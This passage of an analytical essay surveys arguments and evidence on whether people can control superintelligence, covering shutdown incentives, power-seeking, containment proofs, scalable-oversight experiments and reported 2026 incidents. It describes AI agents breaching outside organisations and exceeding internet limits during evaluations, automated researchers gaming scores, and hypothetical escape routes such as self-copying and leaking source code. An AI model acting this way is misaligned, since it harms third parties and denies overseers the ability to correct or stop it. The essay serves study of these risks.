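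Russell proposes building machines that are unsure what people want and treat an attempt to switch them off as information about it. If a machine estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10, the expected value of acting is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the owner knows which case holds and can stop a bad plan, the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the machine does better by leaving the off switch alone.

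The benefit of deferring shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. At 99% confidence, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9. If the owner mistakenly stops one good plan in twenty, deferring falls to about 9.4, and the machine has a reason to ignore her. The proposal also assumes that the machine cares about what its owner wants. Developers would have to train the machine to have that goal, so the proposal helps more with misstated goals than with wrongly learned ones.

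In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that developers have a great advantage because they can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. A commenter on *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control* objects that this assumes people would have substantial insight into how a superintelligence works, and that those who claim alignment is possible should have to prove it. Access to the numbers is a real advantage, but being able to read them doesn't yet mean understanding them. A government deciding whether to race needs only a decent estimate of how likely a superintelligence is to end up with the wrong goals, not certainty from either side.

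### Why a wrong goal might lead to a struggle for power

A slightly wrong goal would be only a nuisance if people could notice and correct it. Bostrom argued that they might not get the chance, because systems with very different goals would need to take the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on. As Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), add that people would use their power to disable or repair a misaligned system, which gives the system an incentive to take that power away. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how a system that repeatedly finds that more power brings more reward could come to seek power for its own sake, as many influential people do.

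Bales questions whether humans would be disempowered even if AI systems gained a great deal of power. He separates three forms of disempowerment. Domination means AI systems use illegitimate power to make people do what they otherwise wouldn't. Incapacitation means people can no longer build decent lives, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement means humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation. He concludes that the most radical forms would require AI systems to be extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting them to gain that much power is speculative. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

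Whether an AI system gains power at others' expense depends largely on the type of power. If it makes a fortune by inventing a better battery, everyone else may be richer too. Military power is closer to zero-sum, which is why Ngo, Chan and Mindermann use it as their example. But Bales's distinction does more to weaken predictions of extinction than to support the leadership claim, because a government whose citizens live comfortably while machines make the important decisions has still failed to get what it raced for.

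Even a system that wanted power might not try to take it. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* assumes that a rational system attempts a takeover only if it sees a realistic chance of success. Suppose success is worth 100 to the system, failure 0, and continued cooperation 40. An attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 40%. If cooperation is worth 90, the chance must exceed 90%. Developers can therefore make an attempt less attractive by improving security, which lowers the chance of success, or by getting the system's goals nearly right, which raises the value of cooperation. Good behaviour from weak systems is only modestly reassuring, because a system with a 1% chance of success would cooperate whatever it wanted.

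*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful agents often settle into arrangements other than subjugation or extermination. This is plausible when the agents can hurt each other, but less reassuring about a superintelligence that no longer needs anything from people. Before that point, there may be a dangerous period like the one Rendall and colleagues describe, in which each side has a reason to strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate.

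### Whether people could stop it

A superintelligence could anticipate that its builder might try to shut it down, and guard against this by spreading copies of itself over the internet, breaking into critical systems to gain bargaining leverage, or persuading someone to leave it running. Rendall and colleagues also quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that the system could send its source code, with engineering instructions, to foreign governments that have little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. The builder would then lose both control of the system and its lead in the race.

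Writers on the subject often compare people facing a superintelligence to gorillas or small children trying to control a human adult. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), says chimpanzees should be careful about building humans if they ever get the choice. But he also points out that people will control many aspects of how they build and empower these systems. For example, they can choose the training data and test early versions in isolation, while chimpanzees had no such control over how humans developed. People are therefore in a much better position than the comparison suggests, provided they have time to learn from the early versions.

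An intelligence explosion would take that time away, but the philosopher David Thorstad argues against one in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, that research runs into bottlenecks which faster thinking doesn't remove, and that large increases in computing power may bring much smaller increases in intelligence. In terms of Bostrom's ratio, recalcitrance would rise enough to prevent runaway progress. Rendall and colleagues, who take an explosion seriously, list his article among what might be the strongest pieces against it. They also say that AI coding agents are already so important to AI engineering that the early stages have arguably begun. This shows that AI speeds up the work, which Thorstad could accept without expecting the acceleration to sustain itself for long. His argument doesn't address the steps about goals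 and power, and a system that took thirty years to arrive could still be impossible to control.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gives a more unusual reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. A machine that builds a more powerful successor faces the same problem its human builders did, because the successor might take all its resources. If the machine understands this, it will decline to build one. This argument may only apply for a while, since the machine might find a way to align its successor or improve itself without creating a separate agent. A company in a hurry might also build the successor regardless of what the machine preferred.

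In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that intelligence alone doesn't give a system the power to change the world, because people and organisations decide what it can access. They expect people to control advanced AI with the methods that already make other dangerous systems tolerable, such as limited permissions, audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. They also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are costly. In their view, a system that took its instructions in an absurdly literal way would fail at small tasks long before anyone gave it a large one.

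This is a good reply to stories in which a machine goes straight from a laboratory to world domination. It works less well against a system that performs small jobs perfectly because it is waiting for a large one. It also relies on organisations continuing to restrict what their systems can access, even when more access would earn the organisations more money or win them more battles.

### Control Inversion

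Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, doubts that they would. In *Control Inversion* (2025) he argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power from their owners instead of granting it. He says that meaningful human control requires people to be able to do five things:

- understand the system;
- change its goals;
- set boundaries on its behaviour;
- override its decisions;
- shut it down in an emergency.

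He thinks this level of control over a superintelligence is essentially unattainable, for three reasons. First, control is adversarial, so people would be trying to hold back something faster and more strategic than they are. Second, even a perfectly aligned system would differ from people so much in speed, complexity and depth of thought that their control would be impossible or meaningless. Third, competition and economic pressure to delegate lead companies to undermine safeguards that might otherwise have worked.

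Aguirre's claim about speed doesn't depend on bad intentions. He imagines a human chief executive who runs at one-fiftieth of the speed of their company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company experiences 400 hours, or ten 40-hour working weeks. In Clark's summary of the story (*Import AI 435*, 2025), the company finds well-meaning ways to bypass its boss because it can't function while it waits for approval. The factor of 50 is within the range given in Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, which describes millions of copies of a model, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei adds that the physical world and other software may slow them down, so the gap would be widest in work done entirely on computers.

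If a company's AI system ran at 50 times human speed, day and night, and made one important decision per hour of its own time, it would make 1,200 decisions a day. A human supervisor who needed ten minutes to review each one could review 48 in an eight-hour day, or 4%. The company could slow the system until the supervisor kept up, but it would lose 96% of the system's output, which would be very expensive if its rivals didn't slow down. It could instead let the other decisions through unreviewed. It could also have a second AI choose which 48 the supervisor sees, but the supervisor's control would then be only as good as the second AI's choices.

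So power could pass to the machine through a series of sensible business decisions, without a revolt. Aguirre thinks this becomes more likely as systems become more intelligent, general and autonomous. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), he explains that existing systems tend to lack at least one of these traits: they may be highly capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope. A system that combined all three at or above the level of top humans could replace people entirely. On this view, the race to build superintelligence would only determine which country introduces an uncontrollable power into the world.

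The chief executive would have somewhat more control than the story suggests. Shareholders control companies whose work they don't understand, and elected politicians control armies that know far more about war than they do. They do this through rules about a few important decisions, outside auditors, and the threat of dismissal. Aguirre's five requirements are also strict, since no prime minister fully comprehends the civil service. But shareholders can rely on courts and auditors who think about as fast as the managers do, and auditors would have to be AI systems themselves to keep pace with a superintelligence.

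A builder could lose control of a superintelligence and still get the future it wanted. Suppose the system ignored its builder's instructions but did exactly what the builder would have wanted on reflection. The builder would have no control in Aguirre's sense, but the builder's intentions would still shape the future, which is what the leadership claim depends on. A country could therefore win through alignment alone. But it would have to get alignment right before it gave up the ability to correct mistakes, and alignment is the step that critics of racing trust least.

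Aguirre allows that developers might reach a controlled superintelligence if they worked with extreme care, expanded capabilities gradually, and built formally verified systems, which come with a mathematical proof that they meet a written specification. (Undecidability results limit what anyone can prove about arbitrary programs, but developers can choose to build programs that are easier to check.) Someone would still have to write the specification, and "do no serious harm" is much harder to express as mathematics than "send no data outside this network". Aguirre says this route would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. A developer that took it would presumably fall behind those that didn't.

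Clark called the slow-executive story quite persuasive, even though he works at Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, and so has an interest in rejecting it.

### A system that obeys only its owner

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it confers and the dangerous technologies it makes easier to create. On this view, the danger remains even if the system does whatever its owner says. He thinks many people dismiss the risk because they find a rogue machine implausible. He also worries that alignment work, even when well-intentioned, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

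A system that nobody controls and one that serves only its owner are different failures, and reducing the chance of one can increase the chance of the other. Let *c* again be the chance that people control the superintelligence, and suppose, for illustration, that an owner who has control abuses it 30% of the time.

| Chance of control, *c* | Nobody controls the system | Its owner abuses it | Neither |
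|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 63% |

Better control raises the chance of avoiding both failures from 35% to 63%, so it is well worth having. But abuse by the owner, previously less likely than loss of control, becomes nearly three times as likely. Only people who can control a superintelligence can abuse it, so every success in alignment research makes the owner's character matter more.

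The methods can also conflict. A machine that always defers to whoever controls it will defer to a tyrant. Developers could give it values that lead it to refuse some orders, but then people would have less control over it, and mistakes in those values would be harder to correct. Rendall and colleagues expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests, so there may be little demand for machines that refuse orders.

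*Liberty by Design* argues that new laws alone could not restrain an executive branch with superintelligence, and that oversight and enforcement would need AI of their own. Equipping them with it takes preparation. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that aligned superintelligence could solve some of society's problems, but that others will arrive before it does. It gives power-sharing agreements as one kind of solution. Such agreements are probably easier to reach early, while each party still thinks it might lose.

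Some people think AI's owners are the only real danger. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who says there is no risk that superintelligence is coming and that the threat is "the technofascists". Someone who agrees with her that superintelligence isn't coming can still worry about mass surveillance and automated warfare, which don't require it.

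### How experts rate the risk

In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey so far of AI researchers on these questions. They received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, about 15% of those they contacted. They asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and gave different respondents different versions of the question.

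| Cause named in the question | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row should not be higher than the first, since inability to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe. The wording of the questions seems to have affected the answers about as much as any settled belief did. The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Rendall and colleagues also report that 40% of the researchers in the survey thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, by 2043.

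Other groups give quite different answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median among superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, was 0.38%. The gap remained after participants had months to argue with each other. The superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolve within a few years, so it's unclear how far their skill extends to forecasts about 2100. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, has said 10% to 20%, according to Common Dreams.

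Carlsmith shows how such a number can arise. He divided the argument into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones held:

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| By 2070 it is feasible to build capable AI agents that plan strategically | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
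| Some misaligned ones seek power and do very large damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity loses power permanently | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, though he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. If the first two steps are certain, his other figures multiply to about 10%. The step-by-step method makes it easy to see where people disagree, but it can understate the risk if a catastrophe could happen without one of the steps.

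None of these figures is an estimate of *c*, because they include the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence and leave out any loss of control that falls short of catastrophe. If someone gives a 50% chance of superintelligence and a 10% chance of catastrophe, and nothing weaker than a superintelligence could cause one, they must think the chance of catastrophe is 20% if superintelligence arrives. Even so, the median answers are hard to reconcile with near-certainty on either side. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence on misaligned power-seeking in 2023, found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that it didn't exist.

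### Alexandr Wang's essay

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and the head of its Superintelligence Labs, came much closer to the control claim in November 2026. He had also co-written, with Hendrycks and Schmidt, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on how the United States could compete with and deter its rivals. In an essay published on X on 22 November, he wrote that superintelligence was "arriving" and that society should not accept a "handover" to AI.

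According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained" self-improvement by AI systems, or over a superintelligence a thousand times better than people in every field. Both are extreme cases, and he leaves room for people to control constrained self-improvement and systems that are merely much better than people. He also says it is lazy thinking for the industry to treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only remaining problem.

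Wang's main evidence of AI's capability was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced the proof days earlier, having found it with the help of the company's Claude model. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reported that mathematicians were still examining it. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* said that it had passed several important computer checks and that, according to Scientific American, independent mathematicians considered it almost certainly valid. Wang argued that AI research is much less demanding than proving the Riemann Hypothesis, so models would probably automate it and improve themselves. He thought the remaining gaps were know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. Thorstad, Narayanan and Kapoor would say that those take time.

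As reported, the essay adds little to the argument about control, because finding control hard to imagine doesn't show that it's impossible. It matters mainly because its author runs a superintelligence laboratory. He has a commercial interest in saying that superintelligence is near, but it's less obvious why he would say that his industry may not be able to control it.

Critics asked what Wang planned to do. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, agreed with the thrust of the essay but noted that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene. Fithian proposed that training of new frontier models stop immediately and that an international deal be negotiated with China. In a follow-up post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang said that the path was not inevitable and that leadership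 mattered more than ever. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and that Mark Zuckerberg had called on all laboratories to devote the vast majority of their computing power to customers instead of AI self-improvement. A company with a million chips that gave 90% of them to customers would still have 100,000 left for self-improvement.

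## What proofs, experiments and incidents show about supervising a more capable system

Wang finds it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence, and some computer scientists say that mathematics rules it out. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) offers a proof that builds on the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable in the 1930s.

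The halting problem is to work out whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever finish. Anyone can run the program and wait, but if it is still going after a year, waiting doesn't reveal whether it needs another day or will run forever. Turing proved that no procedure gives the right answer for every program and every input. (If one existed, a programmer could write a program that consults the procedure about itself and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.)

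### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues define the harming problem as deciding whether a program *R*, run on an input *D*, will harm people. Their proof that no procedure can solve it for every program goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm, that always finishes and correctly reports whether running *R* on *D* would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* ever finishes, does something that certainly harms people.
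3. HaltHarm harms people if *T* finishes on *I*, and otherwise it harms nobody.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether *T* finishes.
5. Since this works for any *T* and *I*, Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing showed that nothing can, so Harm does not exist.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" defines containing a superintelligence as stopping it whenever it would harm people and letting it run otherwise. This requires deciding whether a given program would harm people, which no procedure can do in general. To apply this result to superintelligence, the paper assumes that the machine could run any program a computer can run, that its input could be as complicated as the state of the world, and that it could take at least one harmful action.

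According to Rice's theorem, a related result, no general procedure can decide non-trivial questions about what programs do. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that whether a program is superintelligent is one of those questions. So no general procedure can recognise a superintelligence, even if people agreed on a definition.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof is sound, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no single procedure can correctly judge the safety of every program, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. For example, we don't need to solve the halting problem to know that a program that adds two numbers and stops is harmless.

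Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers as an example of a hard case. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all the very simple programs of a given size. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. When the paper appeared, mathematicians had not settled even the five-state case, because they could not analyze about 40 of the programs. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled it with a computer-checked proof. There is still no general procedure, but people found arguments that worked for those particular programs. The difficulty grows fast with program size, however. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a six-state program that runs for more than 10^36534 steps before it stops.

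A builder could also use a more cautious checker that can answer "don't know", and run only the programs it can prove harmless. This checker would block many harmless programs, so it would not meet Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment, which requires every harmless program to run. But a builder who cares about safety may accept losing those programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. People would want a superintelligence to deal with epidemics, poverty and climate change, and they think a machine restricted enough to verify would be useless for that. They may be right, but this is an engineering judgement that the theorem does not establish. Aguirre, who is not an optimist, thinks a verified route might exist for a sufficiently patient developer.

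The theorem also applies to ordinary software. The paper acknowledges that nobody can prove in general that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war, but people open apps anyway because experience gives them what it calls "practical safety". According to the paper, the same confidence probably wouldn't be justified for a superintelligence. That is reasonable, but the reason is the machine's power and adaptability, which the proof doesn't depend on.

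The halting problem is unsolvable only for machines with unlimited memory. A machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2^*n* states, so on a fixed input it either stops within that many steps or repeats itself forever. With only 1,000 bits, that is about 10^301 steps, so this limit doesn't help anyone check a real system. The practical obstacles are the amount of computation that checking requires and the difficulty of predicting the world the machine acts on. The halting theorem doesn't measure either obstacle, so it is compatible with both a 99% and a 1% chance of control.

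### Yampolskiy's claim that control is impossible

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) makes the broader claim that arguments and evidence from several fields indicate that people can't fully control advanced AI. He criticizes AI safety research for assuming that the control problem has a solution, although nobody has shown that it does, even in principle. Computer scientists normally check whether a problem belongs to an unsolvable class before they invest in solving it.

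He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution for that case should also cover the easier ones, and because people may get only one attempt. He concludes that the best they can hope for is "Safer AI". He doesn't think this is enough, writing that with existential risks "there is no such thing as partial safety".

Yampolskiy also concedes in the paper that a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe is fully controllable, that some types of control may be possible in certain situations, and that nobody knows the status of the control problem with any confidence. This falls well short of showing that control is impossible. The lack of a proof that the problem is solvable is weak evidence that it isn't, since engineers rarely have such a proof before they start, and the builders of the first aircraft did not.

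Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky, now among the most pessimistic writers on the subject, as objecting to the claim that safe AI is impossible. That claim covers every possible design, including those nobody has thought of, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that a solution exists but no one will find it in time.

These two views support different policies. If control is impossible in principle, a pause would only delay the danger, and preventing it would take a lasting ban. A pause could be very valuable if control is possible but unsolved, provided it gave researchers enough time. Yampolskiy's insistence on complete safety also offers little guidance to a government that expects a rival to build the system anyway, because every option open to that government carries some risk.

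### Weak supervisors and strong systems

The proofs don't show how well an imperfect supervisor would do, but experiments can begin to measure it. Developers train AI systems using methods that depend on people judging what the systems produce. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) predicted that people would not be able to reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves, so these methods would not scale to superintelligence.

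The proposed remedy is scalable oversight, in which a weaker supervisor uses AI systems to help it judge a stronger one. In one version, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge decides between them. The hope is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. A person who could not find the mistake in a 200-page proof may still recognise it once a rival system points to the line. Other versions break a task into parts small enough for the supervisor to check.

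Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight holds up as the gap in capability grows. They had language models play four games. In each, a "Guard" tried to prevent an opponent, the "Houdini", from deceiving it or escaping. Every model played both roles against other models, and received one Elo score as a Guard and another as a Houdini. If a Guard has the score *E*_G and a Houdini has *E*_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

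*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400))

A Guard with the same score as its opponent has an even chance of winning. One that is 200 points behind wins about 24% of the time, and one that is 400 points behind wins about 9%.

Engels and colleagues then related skill at each game to general capability, which they measured with scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which of two models' answers people prefer. In their fitted relation, a model's game score is flat below some level of general capability, where the model is too weak to play. Above that level, the score rises in a straight line until the model plays as well as the game allows. It is then flat again, as in tic-tac-toe, where even a superintelligence can't beat a competent opponent. A simple counting game, in which the models wrote programs to play for them, showed roughly this pattern.

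The slope of the line matters most for oversight, because it shows how much a player's skill rises with capability. If the line is steeper for Guards than for their opponents, progress in AI favours the supervisor.

| Game | The Guard's task | Who gains from greater general capability | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | The Guard; debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
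| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group of players | Both, the Guard more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | The Houdini much more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its company | The Guard; the Houdini hardly changes | 9.4% |

A 400-point gap on Chatbot Arena means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. That is a large gap between two chatbots, but presumably small compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence. The debate result also looks better than it is, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

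These percentages are estimates from the fitted lines, and they already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. Suppose a supervisor has a 20% chance of overseeing a much stronger system directly. Four smaller steps would raise the overall chance to 41% if each succeeded 80% of the time, but lower it to 13% if each succeeded only 60% of the time. So splitting the gap into four helps only if each step is more than about 67% reliable. Engels and colleagues find that one step is best when the game favours the Houdini.

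The numbers are not forecasts of losing control. The models acted deceptively because a prompt told them to, and a Houdini that can get past a narrator in a story may not be able to escape in reality. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often mainly because their programs worked, and the faults they planted were no harder to spot. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, which isn't quite the same as capability. Real supervisors might get many chances to catch a system that misbehaves, or might lose control after missing a single attempt.

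Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if people have to pass such a test repeatedly. If each test carries a chance *p* of permanently losing control, and the tests are a time *τ* apart, the chance of still having control after a time *t* is (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*τ*). With a 1% risk per test, that chance falls to half in about 69 years if the tests are yearly, and in less than six years if they are monthly. Yampolskiy's impatience with partial safety makes more sense here, because a risk that a government would accept once could be intolerable if it recurred with every new model.

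### OpenAI's superalignment programme

OpenAI once planned to use scalable oversight on superintelligence itself. In July 2023 it formed a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run many copies of it using vast amounts of computing power. To trust the first one, the team would need a training method that worked on tasks people find hard to judge, a way to search the system for bad behaviour and bad internal processes, and a test of the whole method on models deliberately trained to be misaligned.

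OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. Its standard for success included convincing other researchers in machine learning and safety that the problem was solved.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to the promised share. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. One source said OpenAI never made clear whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or most of it at the end. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" at the company.

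The team published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But its fate is weak evidence of whether the problem can be solved, because the team never had the resources to find out. It is much better evidence of how reliable AI companies' promises are. Replying to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company needed a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing. Kahn describes this as a shift towards testing models under development and away from theoretical work on future ones. Such testing is useful, but it leaves less time to prepare for a system that people can't safely test.

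### AI systems as alignment researchers

Other researchers have since built a limited version of what the team wanted. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as an automated researcher and gave it ten known failures to reduce in smaller models:

- flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes;
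- giving in to requests designed to get around a model's safeguards;
- obeying instructions hidden in the material a model is reading;
- seeking power;
- deception;
- making claims that a source doesn't support;
- social bias;
- violating privacy;
- exploiting a flawed measure of success;
- hiding uncertainty.

Five automated researchers worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour on a single chip, and posted the result for the others to see. A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, raising a model from 60% to 80% on a safety test with a maximum of 100% would score 50%. To combine several tests, Chen and colleagues used the geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that scores 50% on one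 test and 2% on another gets 10% overall, rather than 26%.

The methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the automated researchers had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This suggests that the methods changed the models' behaviour and did not just teach them to pass particular tests.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and gave each up to eight hours to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the automated researchers from a human idea did not help. The automated researchers cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people earned $150.

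The machines appeared to win easily, but they could test and improve their ideas all day, while the people could not. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. The winning automated method was also the best of about 150, so luck probably inflated its score. If random error had a standard deviation of two points, the highest-scoring of 150 equally good methods would look about five points better than it is. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the comparison as direct. They take it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, machines search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

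In another experiment, closer to supervising a stronger system, they had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full training. But the two models were only two points apart on a standard capability index (156 and 158), and Sonnet 5 was working to improve the same audit score that measured its success. The result therefore supports using a model to help align a slightly more capable one, but it doesn't show that repeating this step many times would produce a safe superintelligence.

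A monitor caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. None of those attempts became a winning method, but the count includes only the cheating that the monitor detected. Chen and colleagues warn that a system trying harder to hide its cheating might avoid detection. They also say that automated researchers have nothing to work towards when no test exists for a failure, and that failures which appear only over days of work would take much longer to study.

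In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could produce a convincing but false assurance of safety even if the AI systems doing it aren't trying to deceive anyone. Some judgements in alignment research have no clear standard of success, and people get them systematically wrong. One example is judging how well a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour when it could do serious harm. An AI system trained on human approval would make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice.

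Agreement between safety studies is weaker evidence when they can all be wrong for the same reason. If ten studies conclude that a model is safe, and each has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same assumption, and are wrong only if it is wrong, the chance is still 20%. Copies of one AI model have the same training and tend to have the same blind spots, so a thousand studies by such copies may be much weaker evidence than they appear. Anthropic's safety assessment for August 2026 includes a review by Claude, which could be useful but is hardly independent.

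Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers make mistakes too. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light, until experiments corrected them, and their error killed no one. In alignment research, a mistake could be revealed by the release of a dangerous system. For now, developers can learn from failures because people survive the ways present systems fail.

### The incidents of 2026

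Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, and then moved to contain them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

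At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents, going back to April, in which its models breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Reuters reported a fourth case in September. According to Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past limits on its internet access on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models.

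A week later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release, planned for October, of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

The companies could still stop their agents, so none of these cases was a loss of control in the strict sense. In the Hugging Face case, breaking in helped the agents learn about their score, so they needed no lasting ambition to do it. This is a small example of the argument that very different goals can lead to the same harmful steps. The companies' mistakes also contributed, and better test environments might have prevented some of the cases. But any method of controlling a superintelligence would have to work despite ordinary human mistakes.

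The break-in is less worrying than how long OpenAI took to identify its agents' role in it, which was a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim had made it public. The company in Aguirre's story works at 50 times human speed, and to a system that fast, a week would be like 350 days. A company that takes a week to notice what its system has done can't rely on being able to switch it off.

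The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging, because OpenAI gave up a product launch over a problem found in tests. But the company still has the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states in a heading that catastrophic harm from outside use of its models is unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company. If the same is true at OpenAI, cancelling a public release removes the smaller part of the risk.

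### How developers rate their own systems

The incidents slightly raised Anthropic's official estimate of the risk from its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, still referred to a "very low" alignment risk for the company's most capable generally available model. On 1 September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low", explaining that incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

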